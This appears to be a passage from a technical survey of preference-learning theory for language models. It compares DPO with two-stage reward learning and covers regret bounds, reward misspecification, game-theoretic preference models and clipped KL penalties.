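Xiong and colleagues trained their language models with β = 0.1, and Huang and colleagues tested 0.05 and 0.005. At β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, the greedy bound includes a factor of 4.9 billion, which exceeds any realistic number of labels. Learned rewards often span more than one unit, and a range of 5 raises the largest density ratio from e¹⁰ to e⁵⁰. The logarithmic regret guarantee for greedy sampling is therefore almost uninformative at these settings.

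Some exponential dependence is real. In the earlier example, π0 gives the better of two responses with probability e^(−10), and β = 0.05. Suppose the better response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. A greedy learner whose default estimate for an unrated response is 0 waits at least 22,000 rounds on average before it sees the better one. It loses about 0.5 per round, for a total regret of about 11,000. KL-UCB treats the unrated response as if its reward were 1, while its optimistic estimate for the common response falls with each rating. With T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, its policy gives the unrated response half the time after about 120 rounds.

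The optimistic bounds therefore avoid the exponential constant for ratings, Bradley-Terry comparisons and the reverse-KL case of the f-divergence result. The algorithms achieve this with a bonus that is as hard to compute for a large neural network as the pessimistic penalty. The bounds also still depend on d_R, which is extremely large for a very flexible reward class.

A good initial dataset can also avoid the factor e^(2/β), which allows for estimates that are wrong by as much as 1. If every estimate from some round onwards is within β of the true reward, the policies in the greedy proof differ by a factor of at most e⁴ ≈ 55, as in the two-stage scheme. The same argument then gives logarithmic regret from that round on, with e⁴ in place of e^(2/β). The exponential factor thus comes from reaching that accuracy by greedy sampling alone, and it need not multiply log T for the rest of training.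 The condition is harder to meet when β is small. At β = 0.05, the initial data must determine the reward of every response, including those that π0 almost never gives, to within 0.05, up to a constant for each prompt.

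## Separate reward learning compared with direct preference optimisation

Several experiments in earlier sections used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it needs no reinforcement learning. It starts from the same regularised objective as the two-stage procedure, and early papers described the two as equivalent.

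### Inverting the Gibbs formula

Taking logarithms of the formula for the Gibbs policy π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β log( π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The log-likelihood of the comparisons then depends only on the policy:

Σ_i log σ( β log(π(a_i^w|x_i)/π0(a_i^w|x_i)) − β log(π(a_i^l|x_i)/π0(a_i^l|x_i)) ).

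DPO chooses the policy that maximises this sum without computing Z(x) or sampling from the policy. The policy's implied reward is β log(π/π0).

In the earlier two-response example, π0 gives the better response 10% of the time, β = 0.5 and the rewards differ by 1. With unlimited data, DPO picks the policy whose implied rewards also differ by 1. The probability p of the better response then satisfies log(p/(1−p)) = 2 + log(0.1/0.9), so p ≈ 0.45, the same as under the Gibbs policy.

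### When the two routes agree

If the reward class consists of the implied rewards β log(π/π0) of the policies π in the policy class, both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same functions. The two-stage method then computes the Gibbs policy of the maximising reward, which is the policy π that defines that reward.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves versions of this equivalence for any dataset, however small it is or poor its coverage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited data the equivalence holds even when neither the reward class nor the policy class contains the truth. The equivalence also holds for a linear reward paired with policies proportional to π0·exp(θ·φ/β), so the two methods have the same sample complexity in that case.

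Any difference must therefore come from mismatched reward and policy classes, responses that the data leave undetermined, or imperfect optimisation. Language models have mismatched classes because a reward model gives a whole text one score, while a policy multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.

### Reward dimension and policy dimension

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x,a)), where ψ is a known feature vector. The paper measures the gap in expected true reward, so both bounds include the reward lost because of the KL penalty. The table omits this loss, along with coverage factors and constants.

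| True reward | Two-stage | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Within ε_app of linear | √(d_R/n) + ε_app | d_P/(βn) + the smaller of ε_app and β KL(π_θ⋆‖π⋆) |

Here π_θ⋆ is the best log-linear policy for the regularised value. When the dimensions are equal, DPO has the smaller statistical term once n exceeds d/β², which is 409,600 for d = 4,096 and β = 0.1. Setting β to zero would remove the KL penalty's contribution to DPO's bound but make the statistical term infinite. The best β is of order √(d_P/n), and the bound is then of the same order, so the remaining difference from separate reward learning is between d_R and d_P.

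The different powers of n come from the proofs, although Nika and colleagues present both rates as tight. If the two classes use the same features and contain π0, both methods return the same policy (unless the limits on the parameters change the solution), so the faster DPO bound also applies to the two-stage method. The quadratic-error lemma gives the same 1/(βn) rate directly.

DPO avoids the error from a poor reward class only if its own policy class is good enough. Nika and colleagues argue that reducing β with n makes the extra term in the second row vanish, which would favour DPO, but this requires the divergence to stay bounded as β falls. By the identity for the regularised gap, β KL(π_θ⋆‖π⋆) is exactly the gap of the best log-linear policy, and more data cannot reduce it. Suppose two equally likely prompts share a single feature, and the response with the feature is better by 1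 on one prompt and worse by 1 on the other. If π0 is uniform, the best log-linear policy is π0, whose gap rises from 0.43 at β = 0.1 to 0.49 at β = 0.01.

### Responses outside the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) find that the two methods differ in how they handle responses that the data do not cover. They prove that offline DPO needs all-policy coverage by density ratio, which they call global coverage.

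The counterexample has three responses, and π0 produces only the first two. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so a policy can lower both by the same factor and give the freed probability to the third response without changing its loss. Even if the implied rewards must match the true ones to within √ε, and not just up to a constant, the policy can give the third response a probability of 1 − exp(−√ε/β), which is 9.5% when √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is then infinite, and its regularised value is minus infinity.

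The problem remains even though a language model usually gives every string nonzero probability. If π0 gives the third response probability e^(−100) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same policy has a regularised gap of 0.8 to 1.0. The theorem shows that such a policy can fit the data accurately, but not that training would find it.

The two-stage method avoids this failure if its learned rewards are bounded. With learned rewards between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy gives the third response a probability of at most e^(−90). Song and colleagues' proof uses the KL divergence. If every learned reward lies between −R and R, the tuned policy's divergence from π0 is at most 2R/β, by the same argument as for the earlier limit of 1/β. It is therefore enough for π0 to cover every policy within that distance, a condition they call local KL-ball coverage. If C_loc is the largest density ratio of any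 policy in the ball and C_glo the largest for any policy at all, the two guarantees are

- two-stage: a regularised gap of order C_loc·√ε
- offline DPO: a regularised gap of order C_glo·√ε,

where ε is the mean squared error of the learned or implied reward on responses from π0.

C_loc never exceeds C_glo, but it can still be extremely large for text. At a radius of 10, the ball includes a policy that gives some response 10% of the time even though π0 gives it e^100 times less often. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof also works if C_loc is replaced with e^(1/β), the earlier bound on a Gibbs policy's density ratio.

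The separation therefore depends on the bound on learned rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that could give the third response an unlimited score would fail in the same way. They also show that DPO gains the two-stage guarantee if it excludes policies beyond the KL limit. Their practical version, HyPO, uses unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy to add a reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss. The table shows results for summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models, averaged over three seeds and judged by GPT-4.

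| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL from π0 | HyPO KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO.

The counterexample also requires a policy class that can change the third response independently of the others. Song and colleagues give an example with features (1,0), (½,½) and (0,1) and a uniform π0. Suppose annotators compare only the first two responses, and the second has a reward 1 higher than the first. At β = 1, DPO's log-linear policy gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared responses are less likely than under π0 and the unseen one is more likely. This shift is correct if the true reward is linear in these features.

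### Classes that are too small

Shi and colleagues assume unlimited data, which removes statistical error, and compare the regularised values of the two methods when the reward or policy class is too small.

| | Reward class contains r⋆ | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π⋆ | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | Two-stage at least as good | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

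The lower-left case arises because the two methods define the best approximation differently. Suppose β = 1, π0 gives each of two responses half the time, and the rewards differ by 1, so π⋆ gives the better response 73% of the time. The policy class contains only two policies, which give the better response 50% and 90% of the time. The two-stage method learns the reward exactly and picks the 90% policy, whose regularised gap is 0.088, compared with 0.120 for the 50% policy. DPO picks the 50% policy despite its larger gap, because it predicts the labels slightly better, with an average log-loss of 0.693 compared with 0.696. Collecting fresh comparisons does not help, because there is only one pair to compare.

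Shi and colleagues argue that a language model's policy class is more likely to be too small than its reward class. For each partial text, the best policy multiplies π0's probability of the next token by exp(q/β), where

q = β log E[exp(r⋆(x,a)/β)]

and the average runs over π0's completions of the text after that token. The policy must therefore represent how π0 is likely to continue as well as the reward.

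The experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and three seeds, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output head. The two-stage method did better than online DPO with a perfect reward and a weak policy, but worse with a weak reward model and a full policy. The "perfect" reward was the true reward, so that test leaves out the difficulty of learning it.

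### Simpler rewards

Even if the reward and policy classes both contain the truth, the reward may have a simple structure that the policy lacks. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The best policy for the first token also depends on which second tokens are likely, and therefore on all d features. They prove that a reward learner can reach a mean squared error of order k log(d)/n on the compared pairs, whereas every estimator of the DPO policy has an error of at least order d/n once n is of order d² or more.

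The saving is modest at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement by Yao and colleagues in which a good reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With d = 4,096, k log d is then only 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than d. The estimator must also search over sets of k features, which is generally infeasible. A practical alternative penalises the sum of absolute weights, but its error bound is √(k log(d)/n). At n = d², about 17 million comparisons, this is roughly 40 times larger than d/n, so the theorem shows no advantage for this alternative. An ordinary maximum-likelihood reward fit has an error of order d/n, as DPO does. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a two-stage method, also cautions that these separations are stylised and do not show that reward models always perform better.

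Swamy and colleagues tested this idea by training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human-labelled summarisation comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint. For the two-stage route, they drew 25 responses per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst, so both routes used the same optimiser. As judged by GPT-4o, the two-stage route won by 10 to 12 percentage points across dataset sizes.

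One possible explanation for the advantage of the two-stage method is a gap between generation and verification, because a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If reward learning finds a simple reward, policy optimisation has to consider only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The two-stage method is then provably equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set, provided the reward and policy classes can represent the results. With unlimited data, the advantage should disappear.

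Several findings fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones. A separate reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implied reward did. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, which counts against the view that the extra samples only make optimisation easier. The advantage shrank to about 1 point for two-word summaries, where writing a summary is little harder than judging one. It disappeared when the labels came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference.

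Neither of the last two tests is decisive. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and the reward model may have learned ROUGE-L badly because it has no access to the reference summary for a new prompt. Another result suggests that the advantage depends on the data. When the original comparisons contained only the starting model's own responses, labelled by GPT-4o, a two-stage round from that model did about as well as offline DPO. Summaries were no easier to write than before, so the advantage should have remained if the explanation were right. However, a further round starting from the DPO policy still improved that policy.

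### What fresh samples change

If annotators label responses from the current policy, online DPO can closely follow the two-stage objective. Shi and colleagues prove this for a sampling rule called PILAF. Some of its comparisons use two responses from the current policy, while others use one response from a version pushed further from π0 and one from a version pulled back towards it. Under this rule, the gradient of the DPO loss approximates the gradient of the regularised value, with an error that grows with the reward range. In their experiments, online DPO fell further behind the two-stage method as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4.

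When the reward and policy classes match but neither contains the truth, online DPO can outperform the two-stage method. In this comparison, online DPO gets new labels for responses its current policy is likely to produce, while the reward model is trained only on the original data.

| Difference | Evidence | With fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO can favour responses that π0 almost never gives | Theorem (Song and colleagues) | Disappears if unlabelled samples enforce a KL limit |
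| DPO chooses worse from a policy class that lacks π⋆ | Theorem and small experiments (Shi and colleagues) | Can remain |
| The two-stage method suffers from a reward class that lacks r⋆ | Theorem and small experiments (Shi and colleagues) | DPO keeps its advantage |
| Sparse rewards take fewer comparisons to learn | Theorem for two-token responses (Shi and colleagues) | No theorem either way |
| Two-stage summaries win by 10 to 12 points | Experiment (Swamy and colleagues) | Disappears if a separate reward model labels the samples |

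The last entry holds by construction because the winning method in that experiment was DPO on fresh samples. A DPO policy can also rank its own samples by their implied reward. Swamy and colleagues found that selecting summaries this way raised the win rate, but that a separate reward model ranked the samples considerably better.

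## When the assumptions fail

Several of the standing assumptions are false for language models. A reward class is unlikely to contain people's true reward exactly, annotators disagree, and no optimiser reaches the exact maximum. Theorists have worked out how much some of these failures weaken the guarantees, and they have changed the learning objective for cases where no single reward explains the labels.

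### A reward class that lacks the true reward

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, assume only that some function in the class is within ζ of r⋆ at every prompt and response. They study online learning from ratings. Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to the bonus, which keeps the optimistic reward above r⋆ even though r⋆ is outside the class. They state a regret bound of order

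(1/β) [ d_R log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ].

The first term is the bound for a realisable class. The second grows in proportion to T, so with more data the average gap per round approaches a multiple of ζ²/β instead of zero. With H steps per episode, the second term becomes H³Tζ²/β.

The Gibbs policy of the closest reward in the class has a gap of at most ζ²/(2β). This follows from the variance form of the quadratic-error lemma, because an error between −ζ and ζ has variance at most ζ². At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 for ζ = 0.1 and 0.0125 for ζ = 0.05. Without the KL penalty, the argmax policy can lose up to 2ζ, which is 0.2 and 0.1 for the same values of ζ.

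Linear growth in T is unavoidable for a learner that cannot tell certain prompts apart. Suppose two equally likely prompts have the same two responses, and π0 is uniform. The rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 on the first prompt and 0.4 and 0.6 on the second, but every function in the class gives a response the same reward on both prompts. The closest function gives every response 0.5, so ζ = 0.1. The best policy that treats the prompts alike is π0, which loses 0.043 per round relative to the optimal policy at β = 0.1, or about 43,000 over a million rounds.

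The published proof appears to omit a factor. Functions in its confidence set can disagree on past data by a total squared amount that must exceed a multiple of Tζ². The proof then bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties by d_R, but even with one linear feature that sum grows in proportion to the allowed disagreement. Restoring this factor makes the second term much larger, of order d_R·Tζ²/β up to logarithms, though still linear in T and quadratic in ζ. With d_R = 4,096 and β = 0.1, reducing this term to 0.1 per round would require the class to match r⋆ to within about 0.0016 everywhere.

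The algorithm also needs to know ζ. Hong and colleagues suggest running it with a grid of candidate values and adding a procedure to choose among them. For text, the larger difficulty is that ζ covers every possible string. A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything π0 produces and badly wrong elsewhere, so ζ is large even though the average error is small.

### Low average error and high regret

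Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a small average error can guarantee. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π0, and let C(π) be the average density ratio from the discussion of the χ² penalty. They prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that some policy attains, there are a true reward and a reward model with this error for which the method falls short by at least

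¼ √(Cε²)

in expected true reward. The comparison is with a policy whose average density ratio is at most C. The bound has the right form, because the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits the average error under such a policy to √(Cε²).

An example with two responses shows why no method can avoid this. One response is common and has reward 1/2, which the reward model predicts correctly. The other has probability p under π0, and the reward model also scores it at 1/2, but its true reward is either 0 or 1. The reward model's mean squared error under π0 is p/4, which can be made arbitrarily small by reducing p. If the learner gives the rare response with probability q, it loses q/2 when the true reward is 0 and (1−q)/2 when it is 1, so it loses at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

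Regularisation cannot replace the missing information, but it can stop the policy from concentrating on an overrated response. Suppose a response has reward 0, the reward model scores it at 1, and π0 produces it once in a million samples. If the model scores every other response correctly, its root-mean-square error under π0 is only 0.001.

| β | Chance of the overrated response | Loss relative to the common response |
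|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.00007 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.011 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 0.47 |

The policy switches when β is about 0.036. In general, if a response has probability p and the reward model scores it w higher than the common one, the switch happens near β = w/log(1/p). A developer cannot compute this threshold without knowing both p and w.

A more general condition uses the whole policy. Since the Gibbs policy π̂ of the learned reward has at least as high a regularised value under that reward as π0, it raises the average learned reward by at least β E[KL(π̂‖π0)]. Errors in the reward model can account for at most ε√(C(π̂) − 1) of this rise. The tuned model's expected true reward is therefore no lower than π0's whenever

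β E[KL(π̂‖π0)] ≥ ε √(C(π̂) − 1).

A developer could estimate both divergences by sampling from π̂, though C(π̂) is hard to estimate when a few rare responses dominate it. The condition fails in all three rows of the table, and tuning lowers the true reward in each.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a related result for a χ² penalty on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For single responses, the reasoning is short. Scale the learned and true rewards to have variance 1 under π0, and let ρ > 0 be their correlation. If a policy π raises the average learned reward by G, it raises the true reward by at least

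(1/ρ) [ G − √((1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1)) ].

With ρ = 0.9 and C(π) = 2, the true reward must improve if the learned reward rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. The largest possible rise at C(π) = 2 is one standard deviation, so a well-correlated reward model leaves considerable room for safe improvement. In the paper's experiments, this type of penalty gave a higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities in every environment. The χ² version was less sensitive than the KL version to the choice of coefficient.

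Huang, Block and colleagues implement a χ² penalty without training, by rejection sampling from π0. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-k sampling rose and then fell as k grew, but their method's did not fall. These results all assume that the squared error has a finite average, which may not hold for the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

### Preferences with no single reward

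Suppose annotators prefer a to b 80% of the time, b to c 80% of the time, and c to a 80% of the time. If they compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry MLE gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If they compare only a with b and b with c, the MLE sets a's reward 1.39 above b's and b's 1.39 above c's. It then predicts that a beats c 94% of the time, but annotators prefer a only 20% of the time. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to label.

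Such cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If one third of annotators rank the responses a > b > c, another third b > c > a, and the rest c > a > b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a.

In game formulations, the goal is a policy that no other policy beats, and no reward is needed. Two players each choose a policy, and the first player's payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers its response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The game is symmetric, so there is an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy π⋆, and π⋆ wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the cycle, π⋆ picks each response a third of the time. If a policy always picks response a, an opponent that always picks c beats it 80% of the time. Munos and colleagues introduced this approach for language models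 under the name Nash learning from human feedback.

With a KL penalty, each player also pays β times its own divergence from π0, and the equilibrium is unique. Against a fixed opponent, the best reply is a Gibbs policy with the win rate in place of the reward, so the equilibrium satisfies

π⋆(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) exp( P(a ≻ π⋆ | x)/β ).

The equilibrium differs from the usual target, the Gibbs policy of the reward, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In the running example with rewards 0 and 1, π0 = (0.9, 0.1) and β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy gives the better response 45% of the time. The equilibrium gives it only 15% of the time, because a reward difference of 1 raises the win rate by only 0.23, from 0.5 to 0.73. The win rate also cannot exceed 1, so a reward difference of 10 has little more effect on the equilibrium than a difference of 5.

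Replacing the reward with a game does not solve every problem that arises when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators value a above b by 1, and the other 30% value b above a by 5. Response a wins 51% of comparisons, although b's average reward is 0.8 higher. The Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled labels and the unregularised equilibrium both favour a, because both depend only on pooled win rates, which do not measure how strongly each group feels.

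### Learning an equilibrium from a fixed dataset

The usual measure of error in a game is the duality gap, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, bound this gap for a simple method. The learner fits a payoff function to the labels by least squares and returns the regularised equilibrium of the fitted game, with no penalty for uncertainty. If the class contains N payoff functions, including the true one, the gap is at most of order

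(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(N/δ)/n.

C_uni measures unilateral coverage. It is small if the data cover every pair of policies in which at least one player uses the equilibrium policy. Ye and colleagues had earlier used pessimism to obtain a rate of 1/√n.

The proof first uses the KL penalty to show that the distance between the fitted and true equilibria is at most proportional to the errors in the fitted payoffs divided by β. These errors initially involve the fitted policies, which the data may not cover. The terms in which both players deviate from π⋆ cancel because the game is zero-sum, so an error that raises one player's payoff lowers the other's by the same amount. In the remaining terms at least one player uses π⋆, so unilateral coverage controls them. The gap is then quadratic in the distance between the equilibria, for the same reason as in the bandit problem.

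The method needs no pessimism, but it assumes unilateral coverage, which includes the responses of every possible policy. A bandit learner with all-policy coverage does not need pessimism for a 1/n rate either, so this does not make games easier than bandits. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Cui and Du that games require unilateral coverage in the worst case. This condition is severe for text, because the data must cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy's responses and any string an opponent might produce. The bound also grows steeply as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the factor 1/β + 1/β³ is 1,010, so the bound is smaller than √(C_uni log(N/δ)/n) only when n exceeds about a million times C_uni log(N/δ), ignoring constants.

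Solving for the equilibrium exactly is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play. Both players start at π0. At step t, each computes its expected payoff f against the other's current policy and updates to

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t^(1−w) · ( π0 exp(f/β) )^w, with w = 2/(t+2).

For the minimising player, f is the negative of the payoff. Each update moves part of the way towards the current best reply, and the moves get smaller over time. After T updates, the final policies have the same statistical guarantee plus an optimisation error of at most 24/(β√(T+1)). At β = 0.1, this bound guarantees an optimisation error of at most 0.1 only after about 5.8 million updates. Many older guarantees apply only to the average of all the policies along the way, so a developer would have to store and mix many versions of a language model. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*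 (2026) extends the 1/n rate, again without pessimism, to games with several steps.

### Generalised bilinear preferences

Online learning also needs a model of preferences that is richer than Bradley-Terry but still manageable. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( φ(x,a)ᵀ Θ φ(x,b) ),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition makes the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to one. Two features are enough for the cycle. Place the three responses at equal angles around a unit circle, and let Θ have entries 1.6 and −1.6 off the diagonal. Each response then beats the next with probability 80%. The linear Bradley-Terry model is also a special case, if one of the features is constant.

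Lee and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of an estimated matrix has a gap proportional to the squared estimation error. Their argument works for any strongly convex penalty, whereas earlier proofs relied on the Gibbs formula. In their greedy algorithm, one player uses the current estimated equilibrium and the other draws responses from an exploration policy. Only the first player's gap counts towards regret, which is of order

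min( d⁴ log²T/(βc), d²√(T/c) log T ),

treating the sigmoid's smallest slope as a constant. Here c is the smallest eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ under the exploration policy, so the learner must already have a policy whose responses vary in every feature direction.

For features of length at most 1, c cannot exceed 1/d, so the first expression is at least of order d⁵ log²T/β. With 4,096 features, d⁵ is about 10^18. If Θ has low rank 2r, a second algorithm, which explores first and then commits to one policy, has regret of order √(rT/β)/c², up to logarithmic factors. But this bound is proved only for T at least of order rd/c⁴, which is at least rd⁵.

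The coverage assumption removes an exponential factor. According to Lee and colleagues, the greedy-sampling bound by Wu and colleagues doesn't need this assumption but contains a factor of e^(9/β), about 10^39 at β = 0.1. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Nayak and colleagues that proves logarithmic regret for zero-sum games with a KL penalty.

### Approximate training and a clipped penalty

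The assumption of an exact policy optimiser is easy to relax if one can measure the optimisation error. If a policy's regularised value under the learned reward is ω below the maximum, the decomposition used for Offline GSHF gives a bound on the policy's suboptimality gap that is larger by at most ω.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study two other departures from the theory. The reward model's training data come from earlier policies, and developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled log-ratios, which they often clip for stability. Write ℓ = log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) and suppose the developer limits ℓ to the range from −τ to τ. The developer then measures the value of a fixed policy on n prompts with K responses each, using the learned reward and the clipped penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the measured value differs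 from J(π) by at most

(1 + 2βτ) ( √(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2nK)) ) + ε√C(π) + β E[max(|ℓ| − τ, 0)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L = log(4/δ).

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts and responses. The second is the effect of reward shift. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, and C(π) now also reflects any change in the prompts. For best-of-16 sampling, C(π) is about 8.3, so with ε = 0.1 the estimate of the policy's value could be off by 0.29. The third is the bias from clipping. More evaluation data cannot reduce the second or third part.

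The theorem bounds the error in measuring a policy's value, not the gap between that policy and the best one. It assumes the policy was chosen before the evaluation. If a developer uses the evaluation to choose among M fixed checkpoints, Tang and colleagues add log M inside the square roots.

Raising the clipping threshold τ increases the sampling error but reduces the bias. The sampling term grows at rate 2βα, where α is the sum of its two square roots, and the bias term shrinks at rate β times the probability that |ℓ| exceeds τ. These rates are equal at the best threshold, which therefore clips a fraction 2α of the responses, regardless of β. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, this is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. With fewer than about 20 prompts, the rule sets τ to zero, which removes the penalty from the measurement.

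Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when the developer estimates the threshold from the same data, because the theorem assumes a fixed τ. The rule also minimises a bound based on the full range of possible values, so it may clip too much when the log-ratios vary little. A threshold that suits evaluation can be dangerous in a training objective, because the clipped penalty never exceeds βτ. At β = 0.1 and τ = 5, a policy can always give a response that π0 gives with probability e^(−100) and incur a penalty of 0.5 instead of 10. The bound does reflect the missing penalty, because its last part is then 9.5.

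The same analysis suggests how to divide an evaluation budget. If every response uses the same amount of the budget and prompts use none, one response per prompt is best. If processing a new prompt uses c times as much of the budget as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is c^(2/3), which is four when c is 8.

### Features that change during training

The theorems for general reward classes allow the features φ to change during training, but their bounds grow with the size of the network. Tang and colleagues instead take the reward model's error ε as given. Their bound holds no matter how the network learned its features, but it does not give the number of comparisons needed to make ε small.

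The shortcut described earlier, which treats the last hidden layer as fixed features, can give confidence widths that are far too narrow, because the network learned those features from the same labels. Suppose a learner considers 1,000 unrelated features, none of which affects preferences, and keeps the one that best fits the data. In large samples, the chance that its estimated weight is more than three standard errors from zero is about 93%, compared with 0.3% for a single feature chosen in advance.

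Splitting the data avoids this bias. The developer trains the features on one half of the comparisons, then fits the last layer and computes the covariance on the other half. Given the first half, the features are fixed, so the linear estimation theorem applies if the true reward is linear in them. If the reward is only approximately linear, the approximation error acts like ζ in the misspecified problem, and more labels for the last layer will not remove it.

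Changing the features causes a further problem in online learning, because the elliptical potential argument adds every comparison to one growing matrix. A matrix built from the old features does not describe the new ones, so the count of surprising comparisons can start again after each change. If the developer updates the features only R times and recomputes the matrix from past data after each update, the count grows by at most a factor of about R. Updating whenever the dataset doubles would mean about 20 updates over a million rounds. The regret bound would then grow by only a logarithmic factor, provided that every set of features could represent the true reward and the confidence sets remained valid after each update.
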